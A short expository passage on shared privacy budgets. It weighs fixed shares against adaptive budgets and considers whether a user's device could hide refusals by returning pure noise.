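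Fixed shares prevent this too, since each owner then sees only the effect of its own requests. The owners can therefore choose between a budget that adapts to demand and one whose balance reveals nothing about the other owners. Alice's own device could keep an adaptive budget and answer each request itself, but the employer could still learn something from a refusal. The device could hide the refusal by returning an answer made entirely of noise, which would protect Alice but mislead anyone who relied on it.
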